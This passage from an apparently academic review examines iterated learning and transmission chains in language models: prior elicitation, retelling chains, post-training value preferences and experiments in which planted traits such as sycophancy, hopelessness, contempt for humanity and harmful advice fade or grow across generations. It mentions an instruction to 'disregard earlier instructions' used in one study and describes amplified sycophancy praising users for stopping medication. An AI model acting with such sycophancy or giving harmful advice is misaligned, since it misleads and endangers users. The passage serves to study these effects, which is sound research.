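|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Sizes in two clusters | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Shades in two clusters | 0.07 | 0.70 |

There were only six chains, but the difference is large and in the predicted direction. Perfors and Navarro point out that earlier experiments would have missed such an effect because they never varied what people had to learn about.

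The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that the world affects the end point than to the particular formula. Everyone in a condition named the same 36 squares, although each person trained on only half of them. If people like to give similar things the same name, they have one prior over ways of naming those 36 squares, and the original theorem would predict the same results.

### More data in each generation

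The theorem's convergence argument also assumes that every learner gets the same amount of data. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) analysed how fast a chain converges when it passes on a single number, such as an acoustic feature of a speech sound. Each learner sees m examples scattered around the teacher's value and estimates that value. If the prior is as spread out as the examples, the expected distance from the centre of the prior shrinks to m/(m + 1) of its previous size in each generation. With nine examples, it shrinks by a tenth. As long as m is fixed, the influence of the starting value decays exponentially.

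Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, asked what happens if m grows. When the number of hypotheses is finite, a learner's chance of abandoning its teacher's hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of examples. With a constant number, the same small risk recurs in every generation, and sooner or later the chain changes. If the risks shrink fast enough, however, they add up to a small total even over infinitely many generations. Chazelle and Wang proved that every learner will hold the original hypothesis with probability at least 1 − ε if learner number t receives

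m_t = (4 / d²) × ln(n × t / (ε × p))

examples. Here n is the number of hypotheses, p is the prior probability of the original one, and d measures how different its data are from those of its closest competitor, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.

In the two-rule example, d² is 0.64 and rule B has a prior of 0.3. By the formula, the chain keeps rule B with at least 95% probability if the number of labels grows from 31 in the first generation to 74 in the thousandth and 117 in the millionth. These numbers are larger than necessary because the proof uses rough upper bounds.

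Continuous quantities are harder to preserve. Each learner who sees m examples moves the estimate toward the prior by a fraction of roughly 1/m, and these movements accumulate. To keep their total small, the number of examples per learner has to grow slightly faster than the number of generations, so the thousandth learner needs more than a thousand times as many examples as the first.

Chazelle and Wang found a method that needs far fewer examples. Each learner picks its teacher at random from everyone earlier in the chain, including the original source, and the number of examples then needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of generations. Fewer examples are enough because the lines of descent are shorter. On average, about seven links separate the thousandth learner from the source, compared with a thousand in an ordinary chain.

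Neither method needs new information about the right answer, but the first needs ever more output from each teacher, and the second needs access to old teachers. Their guarantee for finite sets of hypotheses is also limited, because a chain seeded with a mixture of several hypotheses can stay within that group but won't necessarily keep the original proportions.

### New evidence and better teachers

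Passing on a growing amount of data can at best preserve what the first learner knew, but human knowledge also increases over generations, which researchers call the cultural ratchet. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) used Bayesian models and experiments with people to study what makes this increase possible. They varied whether learners observed data from the environment and what learners received from the previous learner. Knowledge accumulated when learners could communicate how plausible they found the different hypotheses, but not when they only observed the previous learner's behaviour.

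The two-rule example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose rule B is correct, the prior for A is still 0.7, and each learner sees one label from its teacher and one new label from an outside source that is right 90% of the time. Learners weigh the two labels equally. The share of learners who hold rule B eventually settles at 68%. It would be slightly higher without teachers, at 72%, because learners give too much weight to labels from teachers who often hold the wrong rule.

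Now suppose each learner passes on its whole posterior, and the next learner uses it as a prior. No outside label is then lost, so the chain is equivalent to one learner who has seen all the evidence. If nine of the first ten labels favour B, the tenth learner's odds for B are about 18 million to one.

Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects to the stronger claim that knowledge cannot accumulate unless people communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. If that were true, Bryson argues, nobody could explain how people acquired the ability to communicate such beliefs. Bryson accepts that communicating them speeds up accumulation, but cites Kirby's iterated learning models as cases of accumulation without it. However, the learners in those models accumulate a language that suits them, whereas the two-rule example concerns knowledge of an outside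 fact.

No real learner can pass on a complete posterior. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025, *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*) calculated how much of it learners need to pass on. Their simulated learners estimated the probabilities of three outcomes. The true probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each learner saw one outcome, updated its belief and sent a compressed version to the next learner. The researchers limited the message to a certain number of bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and used the best possible compression for each limit.

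After 20 generations, learners whose messages carried less than about six or seven bits knew less than a single learner who started from scratch. When messages carried between about 7.5 and 10 bits, accuracy often fell at first, then recovered and levelled off. Above 10 bits, the chains learned almost as well as chains with perfect communication.

Weak communication did harm because the message slowed the next learner down. With a limit of zero bits, the best compression sends everyone the same message, a fairly confident belief that the three outcomes are equally likely. A learner needs several observations to overcome that belief, whereas a learner with a flat prior can respond to the first one. This result depends partly on the researchers' choice to optimise the compression for all possible beliefs equally, including beliefs that rarely arise in the task. They report that the exact thresholds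 vary with the task but the general pattern holds across other settings.

They also proved a limit on what any such chain can learn. If the truth is one of N equally likely possibilities, the chain's final guess is wrong with probability at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N

where I is the smaller of two totals, in bits: the information that learners have passed to one another, and the information about the truth in the first prior and all the observations. With 1,024 possibilities, a chain that has passed on four bits in all will be wrong at least half the time. Because I is a sum over generations, the limit becomes weaker as the chain gets longer, so it does not explain why some of the simulated chains stopped improving.

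Learners can also improve on a chain by choosing whom to learn from. Prystawski and colleagues found that letting learners choose successful members of the previous generation partly made up for poor communication. They cite an experiment by Thompson and colleagues (2022) in which selective social learning preserved complex cognitive algorithms in populations of participants.

Suppose each learner in a large population is twice as likely to choose any given teacher who holds the correct rule, B, as any given teacher who holds A, and receives one label from the chosen teacher. By a rough calculation, the share of learners who hold A then settles at 46%, compared with 70% when they choose teachers at random. Even if every learner chose a teacher who holds B, 28% would hold A, because a learner who sees only one label relies heavily on its prior.

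This kind of selection needs less outside information than giving every learner a fresh label, but it still needs a signal of which teachers are right. If learners instead gave double weight to teachers who held A, the rule they already favoured, when choosing whom to learn from, A's share would rise to 82%. A language model that filters its own output could likewise reinforce its existing preferences.

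### How much of this the theorem can absorb

Defenders of the first view can reply that these cases do not contradict the theorem. The theorem describes a chain whose only lasting source of information is the learners' prior, so we should expect a chain with another source to end somewhere else.

This reply works best for a structured world and fresh evidence. If every generation receives the same outside evidence, as with the size language that ends at 63%, one can treat learners' beliefs after seeing it as their prior, and the original proof still holds. Perfors and Navarro object that learners who see different things no longer share a prior. They are right that the proof then fails, but the prediction may still be close. In the example with one fresh label per generation, learners who see only the outside label adopt B 72% of the time on average, and the chain is at B 68% of the time.

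The reply is also correct for growing data, but less useful. The prior is still a stationary distribution at every step, but a chain that starts elsewhere may never approach it, as when teachers make no errors and the competing rules never agree. The seed is a better predictor of such a chain than the prior.

Having several teachers adds no new source of information, so the reply in defence of the theorem is instead that the learners have misunderstood where their data come from. Smith concedes that the theorem might hold again for learners who realise that they are hearing several people with possibly different grammars. Ferdinand and Zuidema answer that the proof then requires a new set of hypotheses for each population size, and that real learners rarely know so exactly where their data come from. If one can always repair the theorem by changing the learners' hypotheses, it no longer predicts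 what learners with their actual hypotheses will do.

Chains whose learners have different priors are the hardest case for the view that the end point depends only on the prior. Even if each learner knows exactly how its teacher produces data, samples from its posterior and receives no outside information, the chain will still not end at the average prior. To predict the end point, one has to know how many learners hold each prior and how readily those learners abandon what they were taught.

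## Whether language models behave like the learners in the theory

The theorem that a chain ends at its learners' prior applies to learners who share a fixed prior and sample from their posterior. The argument that chains exaggerate the prior mostly concerns learners who choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Researchers can check which description fits a language model by putting the data in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged, as Ren and colleagues did in their rule and acronym chains. Every learner in such a chain is the same model, so they all share whatever prior it has. It is less certain that the model's answers are samples from a posterior.

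### Recovering a prior from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted the chains of questions that Lewandowsky and colleagues had run with people. They replaced the person with GPT-4 and used each answer to generate the data in the next prompt. For each task, they ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1, which means the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) with the probability it assigns to that token.

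| Task | Estimated steps to convergence |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1 |
| Men's life spans | 2 |
| Cake baking times | 3 |
| Film running times | 5 |
| Strength of causes that produce an effect | 7 |
| Strength of causes that prevent an effect | 8 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 8 |
| Lengths of poems | 10 |
| Film earnings | 11 |

GPT-4's most common answers for the everyday quantities matched those from the human chains, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye, from published graphs. GPT-4 did better than people on the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate.

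The tasks about causes provide a stricter test. GPT-4 read how often a gene was active in DNA fragments exposed to a protein and in unexposed ones. Write w₀ for the strength of background causes and w₁ for the strength of the protein, both between 0 and 1. If the protein can activate the gene, the gene is active in an exposed fragment with probability

1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

If the protein can only block the gene, the probability is w₀(1 − w₁). With w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.5, the probability is 0.65 if the protein can only activate the gene and 0.15 if it can only block it.

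Zhu and Griffiths treated the pairs of strengths at the end of the chains as GPT-4's prior. They then collected separate judgments from GPT-4, using samples of 8, 16 or 32 fragments, and compared how well a Bayesian model predicted these judgments from three priors. The three were the prior from the chains, a uniform prior that makes all strengths equally probable, and a "sparse and strong" prior that favours explanations with a few strong causes.

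| | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior recovered from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating protein: correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Activating protein: typical error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Blocking protein: correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Blocking protein: typical error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior did best on three of the four measures, but for a blocking protein the uniform prior had the lower error. Because the judgments came from outside the chains, this test avoids much of the circularity in the human experiments. But the recovered prior was only slightly better than assuming nothing about the strengths. Any prior may have little influence when samples contain 8 to 32 fragments, so judgments based on one or two fragments would have been a stronger test.

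The method also assumes that GPT-4's answers take into account how the computer generates the data. This is plausible for life spans, since one might meet a man at any age. It is much less plausible for another of Zhu and Griffiths's questions, in which the prompt gave a year for human-level AI and GPT-4 predicted the year of superhuman AI. The computer drew the next year for human-level AI uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's answer, and the median answer settled at 2042. There is no obvious reason for GPT-4's answers to treat human-level AI as equally likely to arrive at any point in that range. A model with no prior about dates that added nine or ten years to the year in its prompt would produce the same median.

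### How copying can look like a prior

In the coin-flip chains, GPT-4 read the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. A computer then simulated ten flips of a coin with that chance of heads for the next step. By the twelfth step, the distribution of predictions was U-shaped, with most close to 0 or 100. If this distribution is GPT-4's prior, the prior gives most of its weight to coins that land the same way almost every time.

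Zhu and Griffiths considered this consistent with human priors, but they compared it with human chains from Reali and Griffiths's experiment on competing words. They did not use the chains from Reali and Griffiths's coin experiment, nearly all of which moved toward an even split.

The estimate of one step to convergence is also hard to reconcile with the gradual shift toward the extremes they describe. For the causal chains they used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. If they used it for the coins too, it would not have detected answers spreading out equally in both directions.

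Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a U shape can appear without any belief in biased coins. Suppose a model copies the proportion it sees, so that seven heads in ten lead it to predict 70 in 100. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable, and it ignores any prior. The next ten simulated flips might give six heads or eight, and the model copies that new proportion. Eventually all ten flips land the same way, and the model predicts 0 or 100 from then on.

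The number of heads stays the same on average from one step to the next, so a chain that starts with x heads out of ten ends at all heads with probability x/10 and at all tails otherwise. The chance that two flips in the same batch differ falls by 10% per step, to about 28% of its starting value after 12 steps. The U shape comes entirely from chance and repetition, so an experimenter would be wrong to read it as a prior.

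Cui and Yu tested six models, all at a temperature of 1, by starting chains from different numbers of heads and comparing where they ended. The starting number should not affect where a chain of sampling learners ends, but a chain of copiers should end at all heads 30% of the time if it starts at three heads and 70% of the time if it starts at seven.

| Model | Where the coin-flip chains ended |
|---|---|
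| GPT-4o-mini | At either extreme, in proportions that followed the seed |
| GPT-4o | Almost always at all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Similar to GPT-4o, but avoiding all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Spread around an even split |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly at low proportions of heads |

GPT-4o-mini behaved like a copier even though its temperature was set for sampling. If a model gives the answer "70" a probability of 99%, sampling will nearly always produce "70". At a temperature of 1, a model samples its words, but the model is a sampling learner only if the spread of its answers matches the uncertainty in its posterior.

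GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu suggest that it may otherwise have come close to copying its input, in which case all heads would be the only state a chain could not leave. A model's response to one rare prompt could then determine where nearly every chain ends. Where GPT-4o's chains ended did not depend on their seed, but Cui and Yu do not conclude that the model believes coins always land heads.

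In this test, dependence on the seed fits copying, but it cannot rule out sampling from a strongly U-shaped prior unless the chains are very long. Chains of sampling learners can also depend on their seeds for a very long time. With the U-shaped prior that Reali and Griffiths fitted to their word chains, a difference in the expected number of heads between chains with different seeds takes about 133 steps to halve.

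The other weakness is that a chain can become independent of its seed even if its learners are not sampling. This can happen with maximising learners, as it did in the two-rule example with two labels. When Cui and Yu asked about life expectancy, all six models converged to similar distributions from different starting ages, and they concluded that the models were sampling. A model that always gave its best estimate for each age could pass the same test, because the computer chooses the next age at random, which would keep the chain moving. Cui and Yu acknowledge that chains of some deterministic learners may also become independent of their seed, and reply that this typically indicates a prior. That may be true, but the chain could still exaggerate the prior.

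A more direct check is to give a model the same prompt many times. After five heads in ten flips, a copier would always predict 50, while the answers of a sampling learner with Reali and Griffiths's prior would vary around 50 with a standard deviation of about 15.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides newer evidence that models can infer hidden structure from a prompt. Six open models predicted long sequences from processes whose output depends on an unobserved state. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. Five of the six usually did better than simple statistical predictors. The models were as accurate as certain more complex predictors, but this does not establish that they used the same mechanism. A learner that averages over hypotheses would be expected to predict accurately, and the theorem covers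 such learners. But a coin-flip prompt is far shorter and requires a single number as the answer, so the result may not carry over.

Experimenters can also push a model toward maximising through its settings. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared artificial languages developed by pairs of people with those developed by pairs of Llama 3 70B models set to always choose the most probable token. The models' languages varied less, possibly in part because of this setting.

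Whether a model samples or maximises seems to depend on the model, the task and the settings. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4 and models released in 2024, so current models may behave differently.

### What survives when models retell a text

In retelling chains, a model receives a whole text and passes on its own version, as Bartlett's participants did. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT texts from five earlier experiments with people and asked it to summarise each one. For each experiment, they ran five chains of three steps and measured how much of each kind of content survived.

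| Content that survived better | Compared with | Estimated difference in the share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that go against them | 6 percentage points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 percentage points |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 percentage points |
| Warnings of threats | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 percentage points |

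These preferences had the same direction as those in the human experiments. ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively. In one story, for example, a man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft.

Most of the change came in the first summary, and the next two changed little. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports the same pattern in ChatGPT's retellings but much more change in people's, with 55–60% new words and concepts every time. A single summary was therefore enough to reveal ChatGPT's preferences. Three steps are too few to show where a longer chain would end.

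Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps, telling each copy of the model to share the important parts of a message with the next one. One starting message was a 195-word news article about library renovations with 26 marked details. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and other anchors of the story tended to last, while quotations, attributions and expressions of doubt tended to disappear.

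In other chains, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that emotion faded, especially morally charged negative emotion. This may not contradict ChatGPT's preference for negative content, because a summary can keep a negative event but describe it calmly, and the two studies used different models and instructions.

### Whether chains from different texts meet

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains converged in tone. Texts that began with different levels of certainty, emotion and balance all moved toward moderate confidence, muted emotion and an analytical structure. A third of the details about the libraries remained after 100 steps, so the content had not fully converged. This fits what the theory predicts about the speed of convergence. A retelling contains enough information about its subject for the next model to reproduce it closely, but if the instruction leaves the tone open, the model's own tendencies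 have more influence on the tone.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured this kind of convergence in six models. They started chains from 20 texts and ran them for 50 steps, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They scored each version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line relating the final score to the initial one:

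final score = I + s × initial score

If every further 50 steps change the score in the same way, the score approaches I / (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call the position of an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. With I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, for example, every chain would approach 0.5, and each run of 50 steps would remove 60% of the remaining distance to 0.5.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, with scores quickly converging near zero. The attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. When rephrased, the texts largely kept their initial differences in positivity.

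By this measure, all 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor. But the requirement is weak, because noise in scoring the initial texts can also produce a value of s below 1. A single attractor also describes some results poorly. With two of the Llama models, positivity scores gathered around two separate values.

Perez and colleagues chose not to assume that models have priors in the way people do. A model told to rephrase a text does not need to infer where the text came from, so the theorem does not straightforwardly apply. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe chains that clearly depart from the theorem. They had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row, and each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier. The cycle persisted when they switched between prompts or between models.

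A chain of sampling learners that meets the theorem's conditions cannot alternate in this way forever. But Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which is close to maximising. An instruction to paraphrase also makes a model less likely to repeat the wording it has just read, which may explain why it returns to the version before that. Because the paraphrases kept much of their original meaning, chains that started from different sentences did not arrive at the same paraphrases.

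In the single 50-step story chain in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), the stories changed in bursts and stayed close in meaning from step 14 to step 41. The researchers saw this as a possible attractor, but chains of sampling learners also stay at one hypothesis for long periods.

Content can converge when each step loses more of it. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment by Hintze and colleagues in which models repeatedly turned text into pictures and pictures back into text. The 700 loops ended in 12 dominant visual motifs. A description leaves out much of a picture, so the models must fill in a lot at each step. If the loops keep moving among the 12 motifs, they could be sampling from a prior with 12 peaks. If each loop stays at one motif, the seed still determines which one.

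### What a language model's prior consists of

For a language model, the prior in Griffiths and Kalish's broad sense includes at least how often ideas appeared together in the pretraining text, the dispositions developers added in post-training, and the effect of the prompt. A chain with fixed weights shows only their combined effect. Yet a developer can change a prompt in seconds, but may have to train a new model to change what was learned in pretraining.

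Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute ChatGPT's preferences to its training text, since people tend to write and preserve stories with the kinds of content it favors. This is plausible, but ChatGPT had also gone through post-training, and their experiment cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of the training text.

Perez and colleagues compared two models with their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Post-training moved the attractors for length and difficulty but hardly moved those for toxicity and positivity. It did seem to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity. The base models therefore seem to have already tended toward harmless text, perhaps because developers had filtered the pretraining text.

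The prompt matters too. In Cui and Yu's coin-flip chains, which followed Zhu and Griffiths's procedure, the prompt told the model to "evaluate the bias in a coin", which suggests a biased coin before the model has seen any flips. For some of its chains, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) removed every reference to accuracy from the instructions in order to observe a model's "intrinsic transmission bias". But even a minimal instruction to relay a message is a prompt, so the chain reveals the bias under that instruction.

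### Which disposition a labeler would drift toward

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on value judgments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Republicans and Democrats, gave different answers. They then post-trained three base models on sets of answers in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Counting only the model's answers that matched either group's majority view, they measured agreement with a group as the share that matched that group's.

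Post-training exaggerated the imbalance in the training answers. If a group supplied 70% of those answers, for instance, a model's agreement with that group was typically above 70% on paraphrases of the same questions. The exaggeration persisted when Liu and colleagues used the models' full answer probabilities, so it did not come only from picking the most likely answer. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the proportions in the training data. This resembles the probability matching that Griffiths and Kalish cited in support of sampling.

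The models exaggerated the majority answer in their training data, which need not be the answer that pretraining favoured. Across eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the training answers. Pretraining may therefore have little influence on a labeler on questions that post-training covers in this much detail. It could have more influence on other questions, where post-training changed the models' answers less.

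The type of training determined how easily a later round could undo a preference. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, a roughly balanced second round removed the preference. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one, a balanced round left models close to their earlier preference, and reversing a strong preference required a clear majority of opposing answers. In some sequences that included group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that compares rewards across a model's own answers, no mixture tested restored balance.

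Training also affected how much a prompt could change a model's answers. Liu and colleagues told models that had been through two rounds of training to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. This changed 58% of the relevant answers in models that had been neutral after both rounds, but only 2% in models that had leaned Republican after both and 14% in those that had leaned Democratic.

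A labeler with a strong post-trained preference is therefore more likely to keep that preference or drift toward it than to return to its pretraining prior. In a reset chain that starts each generation from a base model, the model would not have this preference unless it learned it from the labels. The experiment cannot show how strongly such a chain would return to the pretraining prior, because Liu and colleagues did not score the base models.

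A model can pass on a preference through its labels for questions about other subjects. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences label reasoning, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on the labels. The smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers', although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

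## Whether training on a predecessor's output weakens, keeps or strengthens a tendency

Training on a predecessor's output, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights, and a tendency can fade, persist or grow from one model to the next. A tendency that the initial model lacked should fade if a reset chain converges to its learners' prior, and one that it already had should grow if chains exaggerate the prior. Roe and colleagues tested this with a range of traits and training methods and found all three outcomes, but growth was rare except in one kind of preference training.

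### Seven planted traits

The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, harmful advice, and pessimism about shares in the chip maker NVIDIA. For ordinary fine-tuning, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train the initial model on a small seed set of examples that display the trait.
2. Ask the resulting model a set of open-ended questions and collect its answers.
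3. Train a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers.
4. Return to step 2 with the new model.

This is a reset chain. The questions were about personal dilemmas, and Roe and colleagues observed that such questions make growth more likely because they leave room for many traits to appear.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each model's answers to 12 test questions per trait from 1 to 100 for trait strength and coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in any cycle from the fourth onward was at least 15 points above the seed model's, a margin the team chose to avoid counting scoring noise. Because one high cycle is enough, the rule is probably biased toward finding amplification, although growth too slow to reach 15 points within the run would not count.

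### Training on answers and documents

Traits rarely grew when models trained on their predecessors' answers, and whether they did depended on small details. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers passed on per cycle, the lucky trait grew in a small Qwen3 model, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Chains that passed on 250 or 1,000 answers kept their bliss scores roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted at least 20 cycles.

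In a second set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents from neutral opening phrases, to imitate future pretraining on text from the web. Only 12 of 270 runs, about 4%, showed amplification. In the clearest cases of amplification, each generation passed on 30 documents. When each passed on 50, the trait held steady or faded. However, Roe and colleagues cite an older experiment by Ze Wang and colleagues in which a political bias grew as GPT-2, a much smaller model, trained repeatedly on political documents it had written.

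When a trait grew stronger, the answers usually became incoherent. Models with the "lucky" trait wrote almost nothing but emojis, and those with the "hopeless" trait repeated apologies. Amplified sycophancy was more worrying because the answers still read fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the chat runs that had shown amplification. In half of the repeats, they kept the original seed model and changed only the later random draws. In the other half, they also retrained the seed model.

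| Trait | Amplified again, same seed model | Amplified again, retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, reset chain | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued chain | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

None of the lucky repeats grew, so the reversal between 24 and 26 seed examples probably came more from chance in training than from the two extra examples. Hopelessness is harder to dismiss because it accounts for 36 of the 43 successful repeats, and its chains climbed more often than not once a suitable seed model existed.

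That seed model was hard to produce. Fourteen examples were enough to bring hopelessness past a score threshold of 5%, sixteen took it past 40%, and two more took it past 80%. Retrained seed models often failed to pick up the trait, which left nothing to amplify.

Such a steep response could also explain the climb. If a model that trains on mostly hopeless answers becomes almost entirely hopeless, while one that trains on mostly normal answers stays normal, a chain that starts just above the tipping point will move to the extreme. In Smith's simulated populations, one grammar similarly took over once its share passed a threshold. This is only a conjecture about the language models, since the team measured the response to the number of seed examples and not to the share of hopeless answers in a batch.

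### Whether decay stops at the initial model's level

Roe and colleagues did not fit a Bayesian model to their results, so interpreting them through the theory is an inference. In a reset chain, the initial model's output before any of this training is the best available estimate of the prior predictive distribution. If decay is a return to the prior, it should stop at the initial model's score.

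The team reports that fading traits fell back to baseline, which fits the theory. But hopelessness is a weak test, because the two initial models scored only 2.0 and about 4.5 out of 100. Scores had almost no room to fall further, so a chain that was simply losing information would have ended in the same place. Sycophancy is a better test, because the initial models already scored about 23 and 20. A chain whose seed examples were less sycophantic than the initial model would be better still. The theory predicts that its score would rise, while simple loss of a planted trait gives no reason to expect a rise. The team planted traits only in the upward direction.

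Even so, some evidence points to a pull toward the initial model. If each generation copied its predecessor with purely random errors, a trait of moderate strength should grow about as often as it fades. In these experiments, traits mostly faded or held steady.

Persistence could also fit the theory, under which chains that pass on a lot of data converge very slowly. Suppose a trait starts 50 points above the initial model's level and each cycle removes 1% of the remaining excess. After 20 cycles, about 41 points would remain, and the nine-point loss would fall within the team's 15-point margin for noise. If each cycle removed 10%, only about six points would remain. Twenty steady cycles therefore rule out rapid decay, but not a slow return to the prior.

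The repeated increases in hopelessness do not fit convergence to the prior. Both initial models had almost none of this trait, so a reset chain that converges to its prior should on average lose it. The increases are also not exaggeration of the prior in the usual sense, since the initial models did not favour hopeless answers.

### Continued preference training

The tendency grew most clearly under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Each cycle started from the latest model's weights. It used that model's answers as the chosen ones and the initial model's answers as the rejected ones, as if users always preferred the newest version.

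The lucky and bliss tendencies grew strongly in this setting, sometimes to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice barely grew. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter. In the runs where the lucky tendency grew, the range of plausible next words widened at first, so the models were not just settling on a few stock phrases.

When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. It occurred only when the team combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second cycle.

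One explanation is that the prior itself moves in a continued chain, so small changes can accumulate. But a moving prior does not by itself favour growth. Take the earlier pair of labeling rules, with a learner who gives rule A a probability of 0.7 and expects one error in ten labels. Let this learner choose a rule according to its beliefs, produce one label and then learn from that label as if it were new evidence. With probability 0.66 the label favours A and the learner's belief in A rises to 0.955. With probability 0.34 the label favours B and the belief falls to 0.206. The average is

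0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.70

The average belief does not change at this step or any later one. Individual chains become increasingly certain, but 70% become certain of A and 30% of B, so the original leaning is no stronger across the whole set of chains.

Consistent with this, Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they trained a single model repeatedly on its own documents without resetting it. Continuing the chain also made little difference to hopelessness in chat training. Carrying the weights forward is therefore not enough to make traits grow.

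DPO adds a comparison that gives the change a direction. Write e for how far the latest model's trait exceeds the initial model's level, and suppose that a round of training adds k × e to whichever model it starts from. The two kinds of chain then follow different rules:

continued chain: next e = e + k × e = (1 + k) × e

reset chain: next e = k × e

If k is 0.3, an excess of 10 points grows to 37 after five rounds in the continued chain, while in the reset chain it falls to 3 after one round and 0.9 after two. With a larger k, the reset chain loses the trait more slowly, and if k reaches 1 the trait persists. This simple model would explain most of the pattern, including the stronger results with more aggressive training, but nobody has measured k.

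The team also tried taking the rejected answers from the model one generation before the one that wrote the chosen answers. The simple model predicts that the trait will grow more slowly in this setup, and level off if k is below 1, because the push depends only on the most recent change. The trait still grew reliably, so the details of the simple model may be wrong.

All of this assumes that users keep preferring the newer answers, and Roe and colleagues concede that people may stop liking a trait once it becomes extreme. The experiments were also small, with at most 1,000 examples per cycle in the chat chains and 600 in the preference chains, and the team does not claim that the results apply to training at commercial scale.

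### Longer and longer answers

Ren and colleagues, whose theory predicts that chains exaggerate the prior, had earlier reported that a tendency grew under a more realistic kind of preference training. They started from Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. In each round the model wrote several answers to a prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained the first model to favour the best answer over the worst. The researchers did not plant a trait. They tracked the length of the answers, because language models tend to prefer long ones.

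The answers' average length kept rising, and GPT-4 increasingly often judged them more helpful than the starting model's answers. They became much longer than those of a model trained by a method that did not repeat this loop. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. A stronger instruction to be brief made the answers much less helpful.

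Ren and colleagues interpret this as iteration amplifying a bias in the learner, but the bias could equally be in the ranking model. If that model ranks long answers higher, every round rewards length, and answers will get longer even if the learner has no such bias. The effect of the concise instruction shows that the ranker had at least some influence. Ranking the answers at random would have helped to separate the two explanations, because the ranker could not have caused any increase in length that remained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeated preference training can strengthen a tendency, but weak evidence that the tendency came from the learner's prior.

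### Structure that rises and then falls

Guo and colleagues followed the structure of the language itself through ten generations of reset chains, and they planted no trait either. Their main measure was compositionality. They ranked many pairs of sentences by how much they differed in meaning and by how much they differed in grammatical form, then correlated the two rankings. The score is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures.

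| Generation | No filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Seed text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

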